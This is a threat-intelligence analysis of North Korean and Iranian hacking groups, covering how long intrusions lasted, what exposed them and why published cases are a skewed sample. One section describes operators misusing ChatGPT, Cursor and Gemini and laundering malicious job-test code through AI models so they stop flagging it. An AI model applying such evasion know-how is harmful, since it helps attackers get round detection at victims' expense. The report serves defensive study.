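| 700 to 800 | Organisations where he considered the intrusion especially damaging |
| 175 or more | Organisations with stolen credentials that the team verified as still working |
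| 99 | Organisations that took part in coordinated disclosure of the findings |

Most headlines used the figure of 1,640 affected companies. cyberwarrior76 objects that this number rests on inference from the attackers' data and on an unpublished definition of an affected company. A developer's laptop might, for example, contain an old password for a company he left years ago. The figure of 175 is better supported, because those credentials worked. But it probably underestimates how many organisations the operators could have entered, since the team examined fewer than 2 percent of the 96,000 computers. The true number could well be several hundred.

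A company normally cancels passwords that it knows have been stolen. At least 175 organisations had left the stolen credentials working, so most of them had probably failed to notice the theft or to realise how much the thieves had taken. The operators' carelessness let a stranger read their chats but had not alerted these victims. The figure does not show how long ago the thefts took place, and some may have been recent.

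Many victims had little chance of noticing the infection, even if they monitored their own networks closely, because the infected computer wasn't theirs. Stykas found one outside contractor with keys to 30 organisations. cyberwarrior76 reports that Coinbase and Boston Children's Hospital, two of the organisations Stykas named, traced their exposure to a contractor's or personal device.

Stykas's warnings helped. Antipov reports that some of the companies cancelled the exposed credentials. The cancellations were under way by March 2026, about 17 months after Stykas got in, and may have started earlier. But when Price described the talk shortly before the conference, only 99 organisations were in the disclosure process, while at least 175 had working credentials exposed. If all 99 were among those 175 or more, at least 76 others were not yet in the process.

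The operators reportedly didn't notice Stykas or wonder why victims were cutting off their access. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Stykas himself, and cyberwarrior76 considers whether the operators could have discovered him and staged what he saw. That seems unlikely, because several organisations confirmed and fixed the exposures he reported, and a deception would hardly have been worth losing real access to them.

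### The payment server and "123456"

On 8 April 2026 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency, published data from an internal North Korean payment server. Fake IT workers had used the server to report their earnings to their handlers. The data covered 390 accounts and included chat logs and transaction records. DTEX, a security company, partly corroborated the material from its own records.

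Crypto News Australia's *North Korean Fake Dev Ring Nets Millions* reports that the files came from a device infected with an infostealer and showed more than $3.5 million in payments since late November 2025. ForkLog's *Password ‘123456’ exposes a DPRK IT-worker network in crypto* quotes a post in which ZachXBT says the data came from the server. Both accounts could be true if the infected computer held a login for the server. An unnamed source gave ZachXBT the files, so outsiders can't check how that person obtained them.

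Reports gave much attention to the server's default password, "123456", which users had left unchanged on at least ten of the 390 accounts, or about 3 percent. A stranger might have been able to read some of the messages through one of those accounts. But if an infostealer was the source of the leak, the default password may have had nothing to do with it.

The leak could be more useful to an employer than most attributions. A company that finds one of its contractors among the leaked identities learns that it was infiltrated and who did it. It can then revoke his access, although he may already have copied whatever he could reach.

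### How Expel exposed HexagonalRodent

In October 2025, BeaverTail malware infected a computer at a customer of the security company Expel. Expel's investigation of the malware's servers led to a North Korean group that Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, calls HexagonalRodent. He believes with medium-high confidence that it is part of Famous Chollima. The group uses the same kind of fake job test to steal cryptocurrency from developers.

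Expel first found a control panel for browsing stolen passwords, on a file server that the operators had left exposed. The panel was a web application, and the site sent the code for its layout to visitors' browsers, so Expel's researchers could work out what the operators saw without logging in. They wrote a replacement server, filled it with invented data and ran the panel themselves.

The researchers then found more servers and panels. The operators had also hosted a fake company's website on one of their malware's control servers, which made the two easy to link. One panel listed stolen wallets by team and team member but had no way to spend the money in them. Hutchins concluded that managers used it to track their workers' performance. A setup mistake later exposed the panel's database.

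The database contained 31 campaign identifiers and six team numbers. If each identifier belonged to one person, HexagonalRodent had 31 operators. The group's malware had collected details of 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected developer systems. The wallets listed in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million.

HexagonalRodent probably stole much less than that sum. Many of the wallets had hardware protection, so an operator who controlled the computer would still have struggled to empty them. The database contained no private keys, so it doesn't show which wallets he could open. Hutchins traced money from at least 13 wallets to an address that North Koreans were known to control. That address had received just over $1.1 million since 2023, possibly including money from other campaigns. The four governments' estimate for the whole of Contagious Interview is at least $10.71 million,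 which also suggests that HexagonalRodent took well under $12 million in three months, although their figure is a minimum.

The group used AI for much of its work. The operators used ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor, and they created websites, portraits and entire management teams for fake companies with AI tools. A program that loaded the group's malware had long, formal comments explaining each step, with emojis scattered through them. Hutchins considered such comments typical of AI-written code but not proof of it. He had better evidence that AI was used to write two tools still in development, because the operators had accidentally exposed some of their prompts.

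These mistakes were unlikely to alert a developer who had just opened a job test. They let Expel study the group and write better detection rules for its customers, but many individual victims had no security software that could use those rules. Expel also linked the group to malware in fast-draft, an add-on for a code editor. A person with the same full name as fast-draft's developer was infected with the group's malware on 9 March 2026, nine days before the compromise of fast-draft became public.

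### Why security software missed the malware

HexagonalRodent partly changed Hutchins's mind about AI-written malware. He had expected it to be easy to detect, because AI models learn from existing text and tend to reproduce well-known techniques, which security software already looks for.

Most of the group's victims were individuals, and Hutchins notes that most personal computers have no security software. A few victims opened the job test on a work computer protected by leading endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs for suspicious behaviour, but it raised no immediate alarm.

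The group wrote its malware in Python and JavaScript, using Node.js to run the JavaScript outside a web browser. A typical office computer doesn't need Python or Node.js, but a developer may run both all day, so the malware blends in with normal work. The operators also disguised their code with a commercial tool that legitimate companies use to protect theirs, so a rule that flagged everything the tool had processed would raise many false alarms.

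Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* adds that the group doesn't try to move through company networks, which leaves fewer traces for investigators. The case is therefore limited evidence about a larger theft, because an operator who wanted more than the contents of one laptop would have to take further steps that security software might notice.

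The headline also overstates how well the malware hid. Security companies later added rules to detect connections to the group's command servers, and those rules triggered alerts. Carelessness did lead to detection here, because the operators kept using addresses that defenders had learned to recognise. But the detection came long after the infection, and a thief needs very little time to copy passwords from a laptop.

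It isn't clear that AI contributed much to the malware's success. The group's main programs, BeaverTail and OtterCookie, had been around for some time, and Hutchins couldn't tell how their developers first wrote them. The programming languages, disguise and target would also have made malware written entirely by hand hard to detect.

### What AI companies can see

Hackers who ask an online AI service for help send their questions, and often their code, to a company that can keep records of them. In 2025 a MuddyWater operator asked Google's Gemini for help with a script. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the script contained a command server's domain and an encryption key, and that this exposure helped Google disrupt the campaign.

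This lapse gave defenders an unusual advantage, because they did not have to search for the server. While still working on the script, the operator gave the server's details to a company that employs people to look for hackers. A provider that notices such a request quickly can block the server or warn others before the operator has used it against many victims.

Other operators have revealed less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to research potential targets. Recruiters and salespeople make similar requests, so a provider would usually need other evidence, such as a known address or account, to recognise a spy. Anthropic had such evidence in 2025, when several North Korean hackers it already knew about opened accounts for its Claude models. It banned them before they sent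 any prompts, according to Hutchins.

Expel alerted OpenAI and Cursor to HexagonalRodent, and Cursor blocked the user and the addresses involved. OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had asked about subjects with legitimate uses, such as password recovery and server security, and that its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests. Neither company said it had spotted the group before Expel got in touch. A provider may hold useful records for months without recognising them until an outsider identifies the right account.

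### Whether AI makes careless crews easier to notice

Hackers who use AI leave investigators more evidence. Prompts left in an AI-written tool can reveal what its developer wanted, and an AI provider's records may connect several personas to one user. Emojis and wordy comments in the code are much less useful, because ordinary programmers' AI-written code has them too, and a company that blocked every program containing them would block a lot of its own work.

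AI removes some of the signs that used to warn potential victims, because an operator with poor English can now write a convincing job offer and give his invented company a polished website. It also makes malware easier to rewrite, which defeats detection rules that look for a fixed piece of text. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described hackers moving from experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. An inexperienced crew can therefore produce more attacks with fewer obvious flaws, even if it protects its own servers no better than before.

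So far, AI seems to have made these crews easier to investigate but not easier for most victims to notice. The main exception is a slip like MuddyWater's, which an AI provider may catch in time. Providers can catch such slips only if hackers keep using their online services. A hacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computer sends no prompts to a provider, though he could still leave prompts in his code or on an open server.

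AI has also helped some targets directly. Developers who received HexagonalRodent's job tests asked AI models to check the code, and the models often found the hidden malware easily. Several developers then publicly exposed the personas that had contacted them. The operators responded by running the job tests through American AI models, apparently to remove anything the models would flag. A model the operators have already tried may therefore miss the malware, though a newer or different one might still find it.

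## How long intrusions ran before victims noticed

North Korean and Iranian hackers have stayed inside some networks for more than a year, and in one case they copied over a terabyte of court documents. They stayed that long even though each extra day gives the victim another chance to notice an intruder, and a careless one should leave more evidence. Stealing a company's or a government's secrets usually takes longer than emptying a developer's wallet, which a fake job test can do within minutes.

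### Typical dwell times

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection, of 14 days for the breaches the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

The two-week figure understates how long a patient thief might have, because it includes intrusions by ransomware gangs, who have to announce themselves to get paid. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim first heard about the breach from the attackers. For espionage, the median was 122 days, about four months.

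The median for North Korean IT workers was also 122 days, the same as Mandiant's median for espionage. This is probably the best statistical evidence against the argument from carelessness, because these workers are among the least careful people in North Korea's service. They include untrained recruits, and some of them left the password "123456" on their handlers' payment server. Their jobs explain much of why they lasted as long as professional spies, since a fake employee has a real login and a reason to be on the network. The figure may not apply to intruders who break in, because they have neither. Mandiant's espionage median covers spies from every country, and the Iranians among them could be better or worse than average.

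Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's investigations, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers revealed themselves in the rest. ZeroHunt quotes a Help Net Security analysis of the same data, which found that intrusions ran for a median of about nine days when victims discovered them and 25 days when outsiders reported them. Good monitoring presumably explains part of the gap. But internal monitoring may also catch mainly the less skilled intruders, leaving outsiders to find the better ones, so a company can't assume it would catch a skilled spy in nine days.

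### Two years in the South Korean courts

South Korean police, prosecutors and the National Intelligence Service jointly investigated the largest of the well-documented thefts. They concluded that a North Korean group, presumably Lazarus, took 1,014 gigabytes from a court computer network between January 2021 and February 2023, according to Philippine News Agency's *SoKor*. The malware sent the data to four servers in South Korea and four abroad until antivirus software detected it, TRT World reports.

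The Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers* quotes an investigator who said that the oldest malware dated from 7 January 2021 and that the hackers must have entered before then. The intrusion therefore went unnoticed for at least 25 months. Investigators couldn't determine when or how the hackers got in because the security equipment's records from that time no longer existed.

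South Korea's privacy regulator found that the hackers copied the documents between June 2021 and January 2023, The Asia Business Daily reports. The police give slightly different dates, probably because they counted from the first malware, while the regulator counted only the copying. On the regulator's dates, the hackers took less than 2 gigabytes a day on average. They may have copied in larger bursts, but they had time to do it slowly.

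South Korea's National Court Administration made the intrusion easier by leaving ports open between its internal network and the outside for users' convenience. MLex's *South Korean court administration hit with privacy fine after massive data leak* (2025) reports fines totalling 213 million won, about $146,000.

The courts found and deleted the malware in early 2023, but this did not lead them to the theft. When journalists reported the attack that November, the Supreme Court said it had found no leaked documents and could not confirm that North Korea was responsible (The Korea Daily's *A year later, top court finally admits North Korea may have hacked*). The police began investigating on 5 December 2023, about ten months after the malware was found, and by then they could no longer establish the hackers' route or purpose.

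They did recover records from one of the South Korean servers and used them to identify 5,171 stolen files. These total 4.7 gigabytes, less than half of one percent of what the hackers took. The courts know roughly how much other data left the network, but not whose marriage records, debts or lawsuits it included.

The hackers' carelessness helped the police identify them after the documents were gone. Investigators found that the malware, server payments and internet addresses matched those in earlier North Korean cases, so the hackers had evidently reused some of their tools and arrangements.

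### Onnara and a possible tip-off

South Korean civil servants use a platform called Onnara to manage documents and internal approvals. At a briefing on 17 October 2025, an Interior Ministry official said the ministry had learned around mid-July, through the intelligence service, of an intrusion, The Asia Business Daily reports. Someone had reached Onnara from an outside computer through the VPN officials use for remote work.

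The Daum News editorial *E-government holes* says the intrusion lasted about three years. The Tribune reports that the intruders were presumed to have targeted the digital certificates of 650 officials, and that the ministry responded by adding another authentication step for remote work. Officials use these certificates to prove their identity when they log in, so an intruder with a stolen one looks much like a civil servant working from home.

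In this case, an operator's poor security may have led to detection. Kim, whose workstation two hackers copied in June 2025, had active access to Onnara and custom tools for automating his work there, according to The Diplomat (2025). The hackers warned South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command on 16 June, about a month before the intelligence service notified the Interior Ministry. Phrack didn't publish their article until August. The timing makes it plausible that their warning reached the intelligence service, though the service could also have found the intrusion by itself.

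If the warning did lead to the discovery, South Korea found the intrusion because two outsiders happened to break into the intruder's computer, after the intruder had been reading government documents for years. The case would also be weak evidence about North Korean operators, since Kim was very probably a native Chinese speaker.

### Fourteen months in Albania's government

The Albanian case is more useful for testing whether careless intruders get noticed, because American investigators reconstructed what the operators did at each stage. FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) gives this sequence:

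| Time after entry | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| Start | Broke in through a SharePoint server, using a flaw catalogued in 2019 |
| Days to 2 months | Installed web shells and moved to other machines, mainly with Windows' remote desktop |
| 1 to 6 months | Searched mailboxes from a hijacked account, then created a new account and gave it an administrator's role |
| About 8 months | Made thousands of requests to the email servers, which sent back roughly 3 to 20 gigabytes |
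| 12 to 14 months | Connected to the government's VPN, scanned the network and extracted passwords from memory |
| About 14 months | Encrypted files, then wiped disks |

Access began around May 2021, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre. The email theft therefore happened around January 2022, about six months before the destructive attack.

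Much of this activity was easy to notice. An administrator who looked through the list of privileged email accounts could have spotted the new one. The operators extracted passwords with Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool that most security products try to detect. Yet the first response by defenders that the FBI and CISA describe came in July 2022, when the operators ran ransomware and left a political message on people's desktops. They wanted the Albanians to see that, and they might have stayed much longer if they had only kept reading email.

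The operators also left a backslash out of a file path in their ransomware, so it failed to launch a script that would have deleted backup copies and stopped backup and security programs. The error may have saved some of Albania's files, but it came at the end of the operation, too late to expose the intrusion during the previous 14 months.

The FBI and CISA advise organisations to watch for several gigabytes leaving an email server. Such an alarm would probably have caught the theft in January. These operators got away with sloppy work because their victim wasn't watching closely, so the case doesn't show that they could have got away with it at a company that monitored more carefully.

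### Command errors in a Middle Eastern network

The security company Fortinet found that an Iranian group called Lemon Sandstorm spent even longer inside an unnamed critical infrastructure operator in the Middle East (summarised in The Hacker News, 2025). The group logged in to the operator's VPN with stolen credentials on 15 May 2023, planted three backdoors and later copied selected emails.

Fortinet dates the activity from May 2023 to February 2025. The victim had noticed something after about 18 months, by about 23 November 2024, when the intruders began installing new backdoors in response to its first attempts to remove them. By mid-December the victim had shut them out. Headlines about nearly two years of access also counted the later activity, which consisted of attempts to get back in through flaws in a staff attendance system and phishing emails to 11 employees. But Fortinet also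 found signs that the group may have had access since 15 May 2021, in which case it went unnoticed for three and a half years.

The operators typed many of their commands by hand and made errors. The errors, along with a regular work schedule, helped convince Fortinet that several people were typing. Because the errors happened inside the victim's network, they could in principle have raised an alarm. But a mistyped command on a hacked server produces at most an error message and a line in a log, which help only if someone reads them. Investigators found the errors when they went through the evidence afterward.

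Two of the group's command domains also matched ones that researchers had already connected to Lemon Sandstorm's operations in the same period, and Fortinet based its attribution on that match. A victim that checked its outgoing traffic against a list of such domains might have caught the group earlier, but only if the list had included those two while the intrusion was still under way.

The same operators were competent in other respects. They chained four proxy tools together to move between separated parts of the network. Their main target seems to have been the restricted network that controls physical equipment, but Fortinet found no evidence that they reached it.

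### A missile maker's email server

The Russian company NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which makes missiles and military spacecraft, caught its intruders sooner. *Comrades in Arms*, an investigation by Hegel and Milenkoski for SentinelOne, describes internal emails from mid-May 2022 in which IT staff discussed odd connections between the company's email server and unknown outside machines. On the same day, they found a suspicious file on several other systems. Their antivirus software had missed it, and the following month they asked its supplier why.

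The attackers' servers became active in November 2021, so the intrusion probably lasted no more than about six months. GZERO Media's *North Korea hacked who now?*, citing Reuters, puts it at five months. The public record does not establish what the hackers copied in that time.

Hegel and Milenkoski attribute the hacked email server to ScarCruft, a North Korean group, and the suspicious file to Lazarus. They write that North Korean hackers are known for failing to keep their campaigns separate, which lets researchers follow them for years. One of the domains in this case, centos-packages.com, reappeared in February 2023 on a server that also hosted a domain ScarCruft used to deliver malware. This lapse helped link the intrusion to the group, but it happened nine months after the company's staff noticed the intrusion, so it can't have alerted them.

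The operators shut down their command servers on the day the staff noticed the traffic. Hegel and Milenkoski take this as a sign that the operators were watching the victim closely. The operators controlled the email server, so they may even have read the staff's messages about them.

The public learned of the breach because an IT employee at the company carelessly uploaded details of it to a server that security analysts monitor, according to GZERO Media.

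### What raised the alarm

The table compares these cases with two that ended differently, the 2023 attack on JumpCloud and the September 2026 theft from Bitget, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the first dates are those of the earliest trace found, so the intruders may have entered earlier.

| Victim | Earliest trace | Noticed | Known loss | What raised the alarm | Was it a lapse by the hackers? |
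|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean courts | 7 January 2021 | February 2023 | 1,014 GB | Antivirus software | Possibly, if it recognised a reused tool |
| Onnara | About 2022 | Mid-July 2025 | Unspecified government data | The intelligence service | Possibly, if the tip came from Kim's files |
| NPO Mashinostroyeniya | November 2021 | Mid-May 2022 | Not established | IT staff saw odd traffic | No sign of one |
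| Albania's government | About May 2021 | July 2022 | Roughly 3 to 20 GB, probably email | The hackers' own ransomware | No, they wanted attention |
| Middle Eastern infrastructure | 15 May 2023, perhaps 2021 | By about 23 November 2024 | Selected emails | Unclear | Unclear |
| JumpCloud | 22 June 2023 | 27 June 2023 | Access to fewer than five customers | JumpCloud noticed unusual activity on an internal system | None known |
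| Bitget | Unclear | 24 September 2026 | $351.6 million | The exchange detected the transfers | No |

No one has shown that a lapse in the hackers' operational security led to the discovery of the intrusion in any of these seven cases. It may have in two, but by then the hackers had been inside for about two years or more. In several of the seven cases, reused servers, domains and payment details helped investigators identify the hackers, usually after they had taken the data.

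Hosting companies and researchers held most of those traces, and victims couldn't see them. The traces helped investigators once a victim had found a malicious file or strange connection to look up, but they seldom helped anyone find that first clue.

Attribution can also come long after the theft. Kimsuky stole the personal data of more than 800,000 current and former patients and employees from Seoul National University Hospital in 2021, and South Korean police attributed the attack to North Korea two years later (Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean hospital network*). The hospital could have noticed the hackers at any point in between, so those two years don't measure how long the intrusion went undetected.

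### Stolen money and copied files

*North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the exchange's security systems detected unauthorised transfers from its hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet). The company's head said North Korean hackers were probably responsible.

When a thief moves cryptocurrency, the owner's balance falls and the transfer appears on a public ledger. An exchange that missed both signs would soon find out when it couldn't pay its customers. But these signs appear only once the money leaves, and nobody can tell from them how long the thieves had been inside preparing. Cases like Bitget's therefore aren't evidence that North Korean hackers are easy to notice before the theft.

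Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the programs that use it keep working and an inventory would show nothing missing. The copying leaves only indirect traces, mainly records that an account read the file and that data left the network. Employees read files and send data all day, so someone has to recognise that these records are unusual.

Logs can also expire before a victim notices the intrusion. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. A victim with 90 days of logs that discovers such an intrusion at the end has no record of roughly the first 300 days, when the intruder got in and may have done most of the copying. The South Korean courts were in much the same position.

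Data thieves reveal themselves if they demand a ransom or publish what they took, as the hackers in Albania did. A spy service that wants to use the data has no reason to do either.

### Mistakes that did trigger alarms

Hackers' mistakes can help victims notice an intrusion as well as attribute it. The American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed in July 2024 that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean as a software engineer. Malware began loading onto his company laptop soon after he received it. Security software raised an alert, and the company's staff cut the laptop off the same evening. KnowBe4 said he had taken nothing. He already had a job and a login, so a more patient operator could have done the work for a few months, as many North Korean IT workers do.

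Defenders have stopped other operations using traces they already knew about. HexagonalRodent's command servers set off alerts after security companies had added their addresses to detection rules. In 2020, an FBI warning to a media company kept Iranian operators from getting back into its systems the day after the election. The antivirus software that detected the malware in the South Korean courts may also have recognised something the hackers had used before, since the police later matched the malware to earlier North Korean cases. Even if it did, the detection took two years.

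A stronger objection is that early detections usually go unreported. When a company's firewall blocks a connection to a known MuddyWater server on the first day, the company has nothing to investigate and usually nothing to announce. There could be hundreds of such cases for every one like Albania's. The shortage of published examples is therefore weak evidence that lapses rarely lead to detection. It is somewhat better evidence about intrusions that lasted beyond the first days, because investigators write those up, and the hackers' old mistakes seldom seem to have alerted those victims.

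Defenders can't count on traces from earlier attacks, because attackers change their servers quickly and write custom malware that runs only in memory. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, therefore argues in *M-Trends 2026* that relying solely on known addresses and file fingerprints is "no longer sufficient". He recommends also looking for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly making bulk requests for data. The operators in Albania behaved in ways that such monitoring could have flagged, even if they had never used the same tools before.

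Some North Korean tools are built to defeat both methods. *North Korean Hackers Deploy New Linux Espionage Toolkit* (Arghire, 2026) describes one made for long-term surveillance of South Korean car and media companies. It hides a backdoor inside HAProxy, a common program that distributes incoming traffic among servers. HAProxy constantly handles outside connections, so a few more from the hackers would not look unusual.

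### What published cases leave out

The long intrusions show that careless hackers aren't always noticed quickly. They don't establish how often such hackers last a year, because nobody knows the total number of intrusions. North Korean and Iranian groups attack thousands of organisations. If they had got into 1,000 networks over the period and five of those intrusions had lasted a year or more, the share would be 0.5 percent. If they had got into only 20 networks, the same five would make it 25 percent.

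Journalists and security companies also choose which cases to write about, and a two-year intrusion into a country's courts makes a better story than one a help desk stopped within hours. As a result, the intrusions in published cases ran longer than average. The intrusion into the courts lasted 25 months, about six times Mandiant's median for espionage, and the one in Albania lasted 14 months, more than three times that median.

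An intrusion can be short even if the victim never caught it. WatchGuard lists a case in which Iran-linked hackers spent one week, from 20 to 27 February 2026, inside a major South Korean electronics manufacturer. The company's defenders may have caught them quickly, or the hackers may have found what they wanted and left.

Other omissions also make the published cases look shorter than they should. Investigators usually date entry from the oldest surviving trace, so deleted logs shorten the measured dwell time. Intrusions that no one has noticed are missing entirely, both from the published cases and from Mandiant's figures. Suppose Mandiant had investigated 100 espionage cases with a median of 122 days, and another 50 were still running and would outlast all of them. The median for all 150 would then be at about the 75th shortest case instead of the 50th, so it would be longer than 122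 days, by an amount that depends on cases nobody has seen. The thefts that Stykas found give some idea of the scale of unnoticed intrusions, since at least 175 organisations had left stolen credentials working.

A case counts as North Korean or Iranian only once it has been attributed, so the count is skewed towards hackers who left clues. From April 2025 to February 2026, someone had access to the online education system of South Korea's diplomatic academy. SC Media's *South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs data breach impacts thousands* (2026) reports that regular security checks did not cover the server and that the National Intelligence Service discovered the breach. It puts the number of people affected at about 6,000. Park (2026), in *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack*, puts it at up to 10,000 and notes that the ministry waited five months to disclose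 the breach.

The ministry has not named an attacker or ruled out North Korea. The Record cites an earlier estimate by the intelligence service that North Koreans carry out about 80 percent of attacks on the South Korean government sector. That makes them the obvious suspects, but the estimate covers attacks of every kind, most of which probably fail, so it is weak evidence of who carries out the ones that last ten months. If the intruders were North Korean, they were careful enough to keep this intrusion off any list of North Korean intrusions.

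## Whether the visible mistakes represent the groups' best work

Researchers mostly write about operations in which someone made a mistake. If an operator secures his servers, keeps his personas separate and leaves the victim's network undetected, researchers may have nothing to publish. The well-known mistakes therefore come from a skewed sample, and the same groups' best work could look quite different.

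### How exposure skews the sample

Suppose, for illustration, that a state runs 50 careful operations and 50 careless ones, and outsiders expose 10 percent of the careful ones and 80 percent of the careless ones. The public then hears about 5 careful operations and 40 careless ones. Careful operations make up only about 11 percent of the exposed operations, even though they are half of the total.

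The answer moves a lot when the assumptions change (all of these numbers are invented too):

| Careful share of all operations | Careful operations exposed | Careless operations exposed | Careful share of exposed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 3% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

A group that is careful in 80 percent of its operations can leave the same public record as one that is careful in half of them, if the second group's careful operations are exposed more often. Someone who sees only the exposed operations can't tell the two groups apart. Those operations are a representative sample only if careful operations are exposed as often as careless ones, which is hard to believe.

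This arithmetic doesn't prove that hidden careful operations exist. Under the original assumptions, there is only about a 9 percent chance that 20 exposed operations picked at random would all be careless. A long record with no careful operations would therefore be fair evidence that the state ran few of them.

Some hidden operations are careless too, and can look disciplined until someone finds their files. In the original example, 10 of the 55 operations that stay hidden are careless. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) describes two years of spying on victims in 23 countries, which came to light through GitHub's record of changes to the hackers' files.

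The public record also skews toward crews that run more operations. If one crew runs 50 operations a year and another runs two, the busier crew will fill most of the record even if outsiders expose both crews' work at the same rate. The less active crew may still be the one an AI developer should worry about.

The example also uses a single measure of care for everything an operator does. Outsiders mostly see how operators protect their own servers and accounts, and rarely see what they do inside a victim's network. The public record therefore overstates how badly operators protect their own identities, but it may be much less skewed on how they behave after breaking in.

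### North Korea's separate teams

DomainTools' *DPRK Malware Modularity* (2026) argues that North Korea runs separate malware programmes for espionage, theft and disruption. Its spies work slowly and try to keep their access for months or years. They use scripts that look like an administrator's ordinary work, keep malware in memory instead of on disk, and send commands through cloud services the victim already trusts. The thieves move fast and treat their servers as disposable. The disruption teams expect the victim to notice them once they strike.

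On this account, North Korea plans for the loss of its tools. Each team has its own tools, so a security company that exposes a program for stealing cryptocurrency does little harm to the spies. But DomainTools also finds that the teams share encryption routines, ways of loading malware, and favourite hosting companies. A defender who knows these habits might recognise a team even when its malware is new.

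The division is less clear in practice. DomainTools assigns disruption mainly to Andariel. Clifford and colleagues describe Andariel as both spying and earning money, and they found no reports of North Korean spies wiping disks in recent campaigns. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, has warned in an advisory that Andariel sometimes carried out ransomware attacks and espionage on the same day, even against the same victim. CISA (2024) announced the same advisory and listed defence and aerospace companies among the main targets.

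It's also hard to tell from outside whether the state planned this system, because a service that deliberately treats tools as disposable and one that can't keep them secret will both lose a lot of tools. cyberwarrior76 studied the developer scams and saw an organisation that measures output and gives nobody responsibility for security. Each explanation could be right for different teams.

Many of North Korea's visible mistakes come from the high-volume crews behind Contagious Interview, who may not belong to the same agency as the country's best spies. The four governments call these crews WaterPlum in their joint advisory of September 2026. *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Japanese police and the FBI place WaterPlum under the 313 General Bureau. That bureau is part of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, not military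 intelligence. Clifford and colleagues instead count Famous Chollima, another name for these crews, among the offshoots of Lazarus.

If the advisory is right, an unlocked WaterPlum server is weak evidence about military intelligence. The crews also have an unusual workload, with at least 30,000 infections between about December 2025 and July 2026, or more than 120 a day. Hutchins suspects that the members of HexagonalRodent, one of the groups running such scams, started out as fake IT workers and later turned to malware.

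### Rare exploits and very large thefts

Some careful North Korean work has come to light. Lazarus operators run a rootkit called FudModule in the core of Windows, where it disables the monitoring that security software depends on. In 2024 the security company Avast reported that Lazarus had been using it with a Windows flaw unknown to Microsoft. Such flaws are hard to find and lose much of their value once a defender notices them, so an intelligence service has good reason to save them for valuable targets and operators it trusts.

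FudModule also shows that teams can share good tools. DomainTools lists it as common to two units, one that spies on industry and defence and another that steadily steals cryptocurrency. A team's ordinary malware may therefore be a poor guide to what it could use on an important job.

The thieves who stole from Bybit in February 2025 were careful in a different way. They altered a web page, belonging to a supplier called Safe, that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. Their code was in place for about two days before the theft and acted only on transactions from selected wallets, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual. Sygnia, a security company that investigated for Bybit, found that the thieves put clean files back about two minutes after the theft. Investigators still recovered the malicious code from copies saved by web browsers, but they looked for it because money was missing.

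The Bybit heist team probably wasn't responsible for one well-known blunder, the infected developer's computer that Hudson Rock linked to the theft. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion's *Contagious Interview* lists the email address found on that computer, trevorgreer9312, among those used by the developer-scam crews. The Bybit-themed domain connected to the address may also have played no part in the theft, since Flashpoint notes that a later report named a different domain.

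The team behind the Bybit theft may have been careless on other occasions, though. The FBI attributes the theft to a group it calls TraderTraitor, which Mandiant calls UNC4899. The group's operators exposed IP addresses in Pyongyang during the JumpCloud attack in 2023. They may have improved in the next year and a half, or different people may have carried out the two operations. It's also quite possible that the same team cleaned up carefully in a victim's systems but sometimes forgot to use its VPN.

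### Differences among Iranian operators

DomainTools says Iranian groups are much less compartmentalized than North Korean ones, with little separation between missions and frequent reuse of the same malware. If so, an exposed Iranian tool should help defenders find more of that group's other work. But the comparison is rough. DomainTools treats Iranian hacking for profit as minimal, although COBALT MIRAGE combined espionage with ransomware. It also rates Iranian toolsets as generally stable but describes Charming Kitten as changing its malware often.

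Discipline varied even within one Iranian office. Charming Kitten's Department 40 employed both Majid, who kept losing his fake accounts, and the operator who took over Qistas's network. Anyone who judged the department by Majid's work would underestimate his colleague.

Public evidence of a hidden elite is weaker for Iran than for North Korea. In the best documented long Iranian intrusions, the operators got in with stolen passwords or flaws that were already public. They could be keeping better methods in reserve, but North Korean operators have been caught using rare exploits, so there is more reason to expect such exploits from North Korea. An Iranian team might not need a rare exploit to enter a company that is slow to install updates, since Department 40 started exploiting a ConnectWise flaw within a day of its disclosure.

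### What operators did after reading about themselves

Operators can read the same reports as defenders, and some North Korean crews read them almost as soon as they are published. On 11 March 2025 Validin, a company that maps internet infrastructure, published a post about servers used by Lazarus. The following evening, Contagious Interview operators opened a batch of Validin accounts within about 15 minutes. They used several Gmail addresses that researchers already knew from the crews' exposed servers.

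Validin blocked the accounts, but the operators kept trying to return. The company then left one account open so that it and researchers from SentinelOne could watch them. One operator looked up a domain and apparently pasted the link into Slack, and four others opened it within about 100 seconds. The group also followed Maltrail, a public list of suspicious addresses, and sometimes searched for a new entry less than an hour after it appeared.

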